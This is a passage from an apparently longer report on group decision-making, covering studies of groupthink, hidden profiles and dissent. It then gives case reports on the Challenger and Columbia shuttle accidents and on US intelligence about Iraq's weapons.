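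Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. Aldag and Fuller found little support for the full model and pointed out that no study had tested all of it. Esser thought it was too early to judge, partly because the measurements were poor. On one commercial questionnaire, the reliability of the scales for individual symptoms ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. The psychologist Robert Baron argued in 2005 that Janis was right about the symptoms but wrong about what causes them. In his view, pressure to agree, self-censorship and contempt for opponents are common in ordinary groups, even without a crisis or special closeness. If Baron is right, an organisation can't rule out groupthink just because its staff are not especially close.

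### Facts that only one member knows

Groups can also fail without any pressure to agree, because of how information is spread among their members. Psychologists study this with a design called a hidden profile, in which the best option looks inferior to every member but would look superior if they pooled their information. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example in which three people must choose between options A and B. There are seven arguments for A and four for B, all equally convincing. All three people know the four arguments for B and one of the arguments for A. Each of the other six arguments for A is known to only one member.

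| Member | Arguments for A | Arguments for B |
|---|---|---|
| First | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Second | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Third | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Group as a whole | 7 arguments | 4 arguments |

Before the discussion, each member sees three arguments for A and four for B, and so prefers B. If they told each other everything, they would all switch to A. But an argument that three people know is more likely to come up than an argument known to only one, because any of the three can raise it.

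Suppose each member mentions each argument they know with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. A shared argument then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and an unshared one with probability 30%. On average, the discussion will include about 2.6 arguments for B and 2.5 for A. It will slightly favour B even though the members collectively know seven arguments for A and only four for B, and nobody has concealed anything or felt any pressure. In practice the bias is likely to be worse, because people who already prefer B tend to bring up arguments for B.

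Stasser and Titus tried this with students who met in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and each rival had four of each. In one version, all members read everything. In another, called a hidden profile, each member read a different two of A's good points and all four of A's bad points, but all four of rival B's good points and only one of B's bad ones. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, A won in 83% of the groups in which everyone had full information. A won in only about a quarter of the hidden-profile groups, although their members had the same information between them. Stasser and Titus also tried splitting the facts so that members would disagree at the start about which rival was best. They expected the disagreement to draw out more information, but these groups did no better.

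Many later experiments have replicated the basic result. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, with more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the information. The hidden-profile groups also mentioned far more of the shared information than of the unshared, a difference of two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Discussing the unshared information helps. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of the decision.

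Even if members shared every relevant fact, almost half of groups would still fail to solve a hidden profile, because people tend to give more weight to information that fits the preference they arrived with.

A fact that only an outsider knows is unshared information of this kind. The insiders may never hear it, or may hear it once and go back to what they all know. Inviting an outsider to a meeting therefore gives that person much less influence than it seems to. Collecting each person's information in writing before the discussion would probably help, as would assigning someone to go through the items that only one person supplied.

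Familiarity seems to help groups use information that only one member has. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify the culprit in a crime. When every member had all the clues, groups of strangers did best. When some clues were known to only one member, groups of people who knew each other did best, and so did groups of two acquaintances and a stranger. The strangers tended to add up their separate opinions, while the acquaintances put their clues together. One outsider among people who already work well together may therefore be more useful than a panel of outsiders who have never met.

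### Seeing other people's estimates

People can also influence each other without discussion, just by seeing what others think. Lorenz and colleagues studied this in 2011 with 144 students in Zurich, who answered six factual questions on topics such as Switzerland's population density and crime figures. The students were in groups of 12 and estimated each answer five times. Between rounds, some saw the others' estimates, some saw the average, and some saw neither.

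The estimates of people who saw other people's answers converged, and those people became more confident, but the group's average became no more accurate. Their growing agreement was therefore not a sign that they were nearing the truth.

Social influence did make the individuals more accurate, as the psychologist Simon Farrell showed from Lorenz and colleagues' data in a reply to them. By Page's equation, if diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too. Seeing the group's estimates therefore helps a member who wants to know the answer, but it makes the spread of opinion a worse measure of uncertainty.

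In 2017, Becker, Brackbill and Centola reported a more favourable result from an online experiment with 1,360 people. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, then revised their estimates twice. Some were in decentralised networks of 40, where each person saw the average estimate of four neighbours. The average estimate in these groups became more accurate, because people whose first estimates were close to the truth tended to revise them less than people who were far off, and so pulled the others toward them. In centralised networks, where everyone could see the estimate of one person in the middle, the group moved toward that person's estimate and became more accurate only if that was the right direction.

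The two experiments are hard to reconcile, because Lorenz's groups had no central member either. One possible reason for the difference is that Lorenz had only 12 groups of 12 people, which would have made a modest improvement hard to detect. The mechanism that Becker and colleagues found also improves accuracy only if the people who hold firm are right. That may be true of calorie estimates, but in a field where the most confident people share a false assumption, the same process would pull everyone else toward the mistake.

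Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend controlling who sees whose opinions when people evaluate AI systems, and asking evaluators for the reasons behind their judgments. The experiments support at least a simple version of this, in which reviewers write down their estimates before they see anyone else's.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Janis recommended appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's preferred option. This takes little effort, requires no outsiders, and seems better than doing nothing. In 1990, Schwenk combined earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an unchallenged expert recommendation. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out.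 Other experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the hidden profile is stronger. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that a related procedure based on advocacy led groups to discuss more information, both shared and unshared.

Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a sincere dissenter stimulated other people's thinking better than any of three versions of a devil's advocate. In a related study the same year, people who heard a devil's advocate thought up more arguments for the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had now considered the other side. Both studies measured the thoughts people came up with, not whether they reached a correct answer.

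Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate among 201 employees and managers from businesses and public bodies, in groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option at the start, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. When the groups could ask for further information, those that agreed from the start mostly asked for material that supported their choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made members less sure of themselves.

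In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured the quality of decisions directly by giving 135 groups of three a hidden profile about which of four job candidates to hire. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better, even when every member preferred a wrong candidate, and better still when one member already preferred the right one. Disagreement had not helped in Stasser and Titus's experiment, but the later study was larger and varied disagreement more carefully.

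A dissenter can therefore be useful without being right, which weakens the common objection that outsiders know less than insiders. But the useful person in these experiments was someone who sincerely preferred a different option. A company could find such a person among its own staff, and an outside reviewer who shares the staff's opinion would not fill that role.

An outsider can also change a group by holding it accountable. Esser describes an experiment by Kroon and colleagues (1991) in which students played prison administrators dealing with the aftermath of a riot. Groups whose members expected to be held accountable found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly, and made better and less risky decisions. The effect was stronger when members were individually accountable. In a second study, similar results appeared among men but not women, so the finding is fragile.

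### A newcomer joins the group

Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009) came closest to testing the effect of an outsider's arrival. They had three members of the same American student fraternity or sorority house discuss a murder mystery. After five minutes a fourth person joined them, either from their own house or from a different one. Groups joined by an outsider named the right suspect 60% of the time, compared with 29% for groups joined by someone from their own house.

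The groups with outsiders did better because the original members behaved differently, not because the outsiders brought better ideas. Members who agreed with the outsider and disagreed with their friends seem to have found this uncomfortable and worked harder to explain the difference. The groups with outsiders also felt less confident and thought their discussion had gone less well. If this is typical, insiders' impressions are a poor guide to whether an outsider helped, and a company's staff could say that a useful outside review was not worthwhile.

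The effect is large for such a small intervention, but it comes from one experiment. The outsiders were students at the same university who understood the task as well as anyone, so the experiment can't show what happens when the newcomer knows much less than the group.

### From student groups to expert communities

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. Leana's groups had 20 minutes, and those in Turner's first experiment took about 30. Listing things in common with two other students for five minutes is a weak imitation of the ten years that members of an expert community may spend together. The failure to find an effect of cohesion therefore shows only that mild, brief cohesion does little harm, and it is weaker evidence against Janis's theory than it seems.

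The participants also had little to lose by disagreeing. Aldag and Fuller observed in 1993 that the experiments on groupthink had used only students and left out lasting power relationships and office politics. Schulz-Hardt's study used managers, which partly addresses the first complaint, but even they could disagree without risking a promotion. Sincere dissent is probably rarer in a real company than in these groups, and riskier for the dissenter.

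Finally, the experimenters knew the answers. In a hidden profile task, the members together hold all the information they need, and most of it supports the best option, so they can solve the problem by pooling what they know. When a company asks whether its next AI system will be safe, the decisive fact may be one that no employee or outsider has discovered, so a group that shares everything it knows could still be wrong.

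## Case report: the Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. The engineers and managers had contracts and careers at stake, unlike the students in most groupthink experiments. Many of them later testified to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) prints enough of their testimony for a reader to follow the decision almost hour by hour.

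### The joint and the cold

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, ran around each joint between the cases to keep the burning gas inside. The second ring was a backup. At ignition, the rising pressure bent the metal and widened the gap the rings sealed by up to a twentieth of an inch, so they had to spring outward and fill it within a fraction of a second.

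Rubber springs back more slowly when cold. In a 1985 test described by the Rogers Commission, Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then drew them apart at roughly the speed a joint opened. The ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F (38°C) but lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F (24°C). At 50°F (10°C), it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (-1°C), just below freezing, when it took off.

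### How damage became acceptable

The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings. The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 test, when the joint opened under pressure although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Thiokol did not think this was serious, but Leon Ray disagreed. He was an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster programme for NASA, and he drafted memos in 1978 and 1979 objecting to the design. The Commission found no reply to either.

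Gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, eroding it by 0.053 inches. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol argued that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held its seal in the laboratory. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5%. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in the joint at a booster's nozzle lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the gas reached the backup ring. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on launches, but he waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's.

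The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, attacked this kind of reasoning about margins in his appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which a cut made a ring fail in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

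In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept a warning sign it once treated as abnormal. Vaughan found the same sequence repeatedly in the O-ring records. Engineers found damage, acknowledged the risk, studied it, judged it acceptable and flew again, and each judgment became the starting point for the next. Nobody had to break a rule, and the engineers took part as well as the managers. The warnings were also harder to read at the time than afterwards, because some flights had damage and others had none. The worst leak of gas past a ring between the cases followed a freeze in January 1985 that Thiokol described as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so another such freeze a year later seemed unlikely.

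Some of the engineers never accepted the damage to the seals. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, warned his vice-president that a failure could kill the crew, and asked for a dedicated team to fix the joint. The team existed by October but was getting little support, and his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" Two months later Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed, although nobody had solved it. The engineer who drafted the request told the Commission he had done so because he was asked to.

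### The teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site in Florida would fall to around 20°F overnight. They asked for a telephone conference with NASA, and the main session began at 8.45 that evening. Boisjoly explained that cold would slow the rings down. His main evidence was the flight of January 1985, the coldest so far, when the rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Gas had got past the first ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it black. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When the others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

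George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled. Mulloy argued that the data did not undermine the existing case for flying, and that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Others remembered him asking whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April, and he accepted that he might have used some of those words. But Hardy also said he would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its advice.

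Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch, and gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then made the decision among themselves. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer ever spoke in favour of launching. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

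Lund later explained his change of mind by saying that Thiokol was used to having to convince Marshall that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening, he said, the company found itself trying to prove that they would fail, and it could not. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Accounts differ on how hard Marshall pushed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data, and Mulloy denied it.

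The objection never reached the people in charge of the launch. Late that night Mulloy spoke to the manager of the shuttle programme about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. He thought they were an issue for his own level of management, which had already resolved it. Four senior officials told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known, though hindsight may have influenced his answer.

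### The undamaged flights

The managers looked for a link between temperature and damage by comparing only the seven earlier flights on which gas had damaged the rings in the joints between the cases. Those flights took off at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, so damage seemed to happen at almost any temperature. The comparison left out the flights without damage, all of which took off at 66°F or above.

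| Temperature of the joints | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The Rogers Commission reported damage on four out of four cold flights and three out of twenty warm ones. The boosters from one of the warm flights were lost at sea before anyone could inspect them, so three out of nineteen is more accurate. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

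The table makes the evidence look slightly clearer than it is. It includes only the joints between the cases, the kind that failed on Challenger. If the nozzle joints are counted too, ten of the nineteen warm flights had damage, and the cold flights' record would arise by chance about one time in nine. In early 1984 NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check the joints between the cases for leaks, and the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. All four cold flights came after this change, so it could also explain their damage. But eleven warm flights came after it too, and only two of those had damage between the cases, so the higher pressure cannot account for the whole pattern.

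In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a model to the 23 flights and estimated that launching at 31°F carried at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure in one of these joints. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut their estimate to about 2%. The 31°F figure is very uncertain because it depends on the fitted curve holding 22 degrees below any previous flight, but 13% is a terrible risk for a crewed launch. Yet if the true figure was near 13%, Challenger would most likely have flown safely, and the managers could have cited that success when considering the next cold launch.

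### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while the working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman observed that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, but the managers set that record aside because those rockets had carried no people. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring a mature booster's failure rate a little below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. Shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost, or about one in every 68 flights.

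Some engineers were more worried than others. When Feynman asked about the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, and those at Marshall at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA estimated it at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman could not tell whether the managers believed their figure or used it to reassure the government that paid for the programme.

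### Why the launch went ahead

Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) tested the groupthink explanation by sorting statements in the Commission's report into evidence for and against it. They found about twice as many statements for it as against it, and the proportion for it rose in the last day before launch. Some of Janis's symptoms were present. Reinartz took silence for agreement, and Marshall's director said he had understood that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. But the Commission had already decided that the process was flawed when it wrote the report, which probably affected Esser and Lindoerfer's results. Boisjoly and Thompson also argued openly and were never persuaded, so the group lacked the shared conviction that Janis described.

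Customer pressure explains Thiokol's reversal more directly. The booster contract was worth about $800 million when NASA awarded it. But the contract also gave Thiokol a reason for caution, since Boisjoly had warned in 1985 that the company might lose it to a competitor if it failed to fix the seals. Mason also said that the remarks by Hardy and Mulloy had made little difference to him. And pressure on one evening cannot explain why both engineers and managers had approved flights with damaged rings for years.

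Vaughan's account is strongest on those years. On the last evening the engineers treated the cold as abnormal, so they had not normalized everything. Vaughan answers that people in NASA's engineering culture expected numbers, and that the engineers' case was weak by the usual standards of that culture. One of Boisjoly's own charts that night listed the reasons it had been safe to keep flying. Years of accepting damage had made flying the default, so NASA, as a dissatisfied customer, only had to ask for proof that it was unsafe.

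The graphic designer and statistician Edward Tufte blamed the engineers' presentation. He argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that a chart plotting damage against temperature for every flight would have stopped the launch, but none of the 13 charts they sent NASA did this. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues replied in the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* that the engineers had tried to get the temperatures for all the flights but did not have them. Tufte's own chart mixes the temperature of the rings with that of the air. It also scores mainly how much rubber had burned away, whereas the engineers were worried about gas blowing past a ring before it sealed. NASA cited a flight at 75°F against the engineers, but the soot from this gas was light grey on that flight and covered 30 to 40 degrees of the joint's circumference. On the flight at 53°F it was jet black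 and covered 80 degrees of one joint and 110 degrees of another, so the comparison supported the engineers' view.

Boisjoly was defending himself, but the reply is persuasive about who deserves the blame. It does not show, however, that the right chart would have failed to convince NASA. The Rogers Commission assembled the temperatures within months, so the information existed, though it was scattered across two organisations. NASA's safety staff were supposed to look for such patterns, but according to the Commission they did little or no trend analysis on the O-rings, and nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference.

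The inquiries disagreed about whether NASA's leaders were ignorant of the danger or failed to act on it. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work later in 1986, put less weight on poor communication and blamed several years of bad technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol. The two inquiries seem to have meant different dangers. Managers from Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on the damaged rings in August 1985. They described the lack of a good backup seal as most critical, but still concluded that it was safe to fly. Headquarters therefore knew that the joint was weak and did not ground the shuttle, but it didn't know that the engineers thought the cold on the night before the launch made the joint much worse.

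### The outsiders

Experts from other organisations had noticed the problem early. In 1979 Ray took the test results to two makers of O-rings. One of them, Precision Rubber Products, thought NASA was asking the ring to do more than it was designed for and should consider a different kind of seal. The Commission found no record that anyone told Thiokol. A committee that NASA set up in 1980 to certify the shuttle asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings at 40 to 90°F. NASA answered that the tests already done or planned were enough. In 1984 the chief engineer of another booster contractor wrote to Mulloy that the joint was more likely to fail than the one on the older Titan rocket. These experts knew enough to help, but none of them could make NASA change the design.

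NASA also had a standing outside panel, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. It had up to nine members, as many as four of them from NASA, and its staff were NASA employees. From 1971 it reviewed many parts of the shuttle programme, including the tyres, the brakes and the boosters' nozzles, but the Rogers Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the joint. The Commission did not blame the panel, because the panel's remit was so broad. A few part-time reviewers were unlikely to find one bad joint in such a complicated machine unless someone inside NASA told them where to look.

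Somebody inside NASA did help the Commission. At a televised hearing in February 1986, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp, dropped it into a glass of ice water, and showed that it did not spring back when he released it. Thiokol had measured this effect in 1985 and reported it to Marshall that August. Another commissioner, General Donald Kutyna, had prompted Feynman to think about cold rubber. Kutyna later said he had learned of the problem from Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, who had quietly handed him NASA's test results. Feynman publicized a known problem, although people often tell the story as if a brilliant outsider had seen what NASA missed. He could make the problem hard to ignore because he was famous, did not work for NASA, and had a hearing room full of cameras.

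### Columbia

The outside inquiry led to a fix for the joint. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years and redesigned the boosters, and no booster joint failed in the remaining 110 flights. NASA also became more open to outside experts. In 1988 the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, a National Research Council group, called NASA's new method of ranking critical parts a significant step forward, though it had some concerns. The same year NASA invited the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell to study the shuttle. She recalls in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that she chose the heat-resistant tiles because the head of mission safety and some astronauts told her they were worried about them. Her 1990 study with Paul Fischbeck identified insulation falling from the fuel tank as one possible cause of tile damage.

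On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck a panel on the front edge of its wing. Paté-Cornell had studied the shuttle's tiles, not this panel, but she had warned about debris from the same source.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found a history much like that of the O-rings. The shuttle's design rules did not allow debris to hit it, yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Because the shuttle always returned, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. As with Challenger, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

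The Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office. NASA created one, but the Columbia board found that safety work across the agency was still funded by the programmes it was supposed to check. The board concluded that NASA had never corrected the organisational failures behind Challenger. Vaughan had worked with the board, so it was inclined to see the resemblance, and nobody has studied the warnings before NASA's safe flights as closely as those before the accidents. But the finding about funding does not depend on her theory. NASA accepted the outsiders' advice on the joint, which it could redesign once and test. An independent safety office would have needed the power to stop NASA's launches for as long as the shuttle flew, and NASA never gave its safety office that independence.

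## Case report: the intelligence on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, less than six months before the United States invaded Iraq, US intelligence agencies reported that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear weapons programme. They were wrong on all three counts. Their task was harder than that of the Challenger engineers, who could examine burned O-rings after a flight, because the analysts were judging a secretive, hostile country where the United States had no embassy.

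### The estimate and the search

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment. Senators asked for one on Iraq in September 2002, shortly before Congress voted on the war. The agencies usually take months over an estimate, but they finished this one in about three weeks. They judged in the CIA's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) that Iraq probably had 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents and that it was making biological agents in mobile factories. Most of them also thought that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would have a bomb by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it.

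After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its biological weapons soon afterwards. It found no substantial chemical stockpile. The agencies had been right about little except Iraq's missiles, some of which exceeded the range allowed by the United Nations. Saddam had got rid of the weapons to win relief from sanctions, but he kept obstructing inspectors because he also wanted to look strong. Only a handful of his advisers knew about some of these decisions.

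President Bush appointed a commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) traces the error to an earlier underestimate. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than almost anyone had expected. Analysts were determined not to be fooled again. They started from the reasonable suspicion that Iraq was still hiding weapons, and over the next decade they came to treat it as a fact.

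### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy a very large number of strong aluminium tubes. Authorities abroad seized a shipment, so the analysts had samples to study. The tubes might have been for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for a bomb, or for the bodies of ordinary 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

The CIA thought the tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, disagreed because they considered the tubes too narrow and their walls too thick. One of the department's laboratories found that a centrifuge made from such a tube could enrich uranium, but that the prototype Iraq had built before the Gulf War was four to five times as effective. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker centrifuges to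 make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, far more than any country with a covert programme had ever run.

The rocket explanation fitted much better. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the CIA was more confident in its view because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, thought the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. The center's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. In September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

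When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. As the WMD Commission observed, the analysts now had a theory that almost nothing could disprove, because they read both confirming and contradictory facts as support for it.

In the estimate, the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) dissented on the tubes. The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because of other evidence such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and a report that it was seeking uranium from Niger.

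| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without them? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department (INR) | No | No | Not shown |

A reader who trusted the Energy Department about the tubes and the CIA about everything else would have rejected the conclusion both agencies supported, that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The estimate reported that "most agencies" believed this conclusion, which made two incompatible arguments look like agreement. It also gave the Energy Department's view no extra weight, although the department knew the most about centrifuges.

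### Curveball

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed his account to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which distributed almost 100 reports based on it between January 2000 and September 2001. He said that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological agents so that it could avoid inspectors, and that one had been producing agents since 1997.

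The DIA did not try to find out whether he was telling the truth. Its officers thought their job was to pass on his reports and the analysts' job was to check him. The analysts could only check whether his story was technically plausible and consistent with other reports, and it was.

Warnings reached the CIA from the start. An American who met Curveball in May 2000 noticed that he had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001, two foreign services noted that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path his mobile factories supposedly took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive the satellites. In April 2002, a foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator, though it tended to believe much of what he said. That autumn, a German official told a CIA division chief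 over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up.

On 19 December 2002, the CIA held a meeting to settle whether Curveball was reliable. An operations officer from the division argued heatedly that nobody had properly vetted him. A biological weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, accurate and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst as the "master" of the case. Seven weeks later, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile factories to the United Nations Security Council. Powell had spent days at the CIA trying to remove weak material from his speech, but nobody told him about the doubts about Curveball. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, who does not remember it. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

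Some people inside the CIA knew the danger of relying on Curveball, but their warning did not reach the person who needed it. On the larger question, nobody in the agencies knew that Iraq had no weapons.

### One source counted several times

The estimate attributed the mobile factories to several sources. There were four, but three had provided only one report each. One of the three came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, so analysts kept using it. Another took back his story after the invasion.

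Four independent reports justify much more confidence than four reports from one source. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the factories exist, and that a source is three times as likely to report them if they exist as if they don't. Four independent reports raise the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If all four come from one man repeating himself, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%, and more reports from him don't change them. CIA readers usually could not tell from a series of reports whether it came from one source or several.

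Curveball also influenced judgments on subjects he had not reported on. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that chemical weapons specialists had been moving toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons pushed them the other way, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. A reader of the estimate would have seen two separate findings that seemed to support each other. The Commission called this "layering", meaning that analysts built one judgment on another and left out the doubts about the first.

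The other main evidence for recent chemical production came from satellite pictures that seemed to show growing traffic at ammunition depots. The analysts did not realise that the number of pictures taken of suspected weapons sites had more than doubled between 2001 and 2002. Much of the apparent increase in traffic may have come from having more pictures. After the war, imagery specialists concluded that the trucks had probably been doing routine maintenance and supply work.

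The division chief who had heard about Curveball over lunch thought at the time that it was "no big deal". He assumed that other sources supported the case and could not imagine that most of the evidence came from Curveball.

### What the inspectors found

Inspectors from the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) returned to Iraq in November 2002, after nearly four years away. They were outsiders with technical expertise, and unlike the American analysts, they could visit suspected sites and examine them.

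On 14 February 2003, Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that they had carried out more than 400 inspections and found no banned weapons except a small number of empty chemical munitions. But Iraq had failed to account for large quantities of old material, and Blix warned the Council against concluding either that banned weapons existed or that they didn't. On 7 March, he said his teams had found no evidence of mobile biological factories and would need months to finish their work.

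Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, was more definite. He told the Council on 7 March that three months of inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme, and that the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets. He also reported that documents about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were forgeries. One of them referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA had had access to copies since October 2002 and had not checked them properly.

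The American agencies did not change their minds. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which published its own inquiry in July 2004, found that analysts thought the inspectors had failed to find weapons because they were inexperienced in dealing with Iraqi deception. The CIA responded to the IAEA's work on the tubes by suggesting that Iraq was fooling the IAEA.

A search that finds nothing is some evidence that there is nothing to find, even when deception is possible. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and thinks it hides them so well that any one search has only a 20% chance of finding them. If the searches are independent, ten failures in a row should reduce the analyst's confidence to about 49%. Real searches are not fully independent, because a good hiding method may defeat all of them, so confidence should fall by less, but it should still fall.

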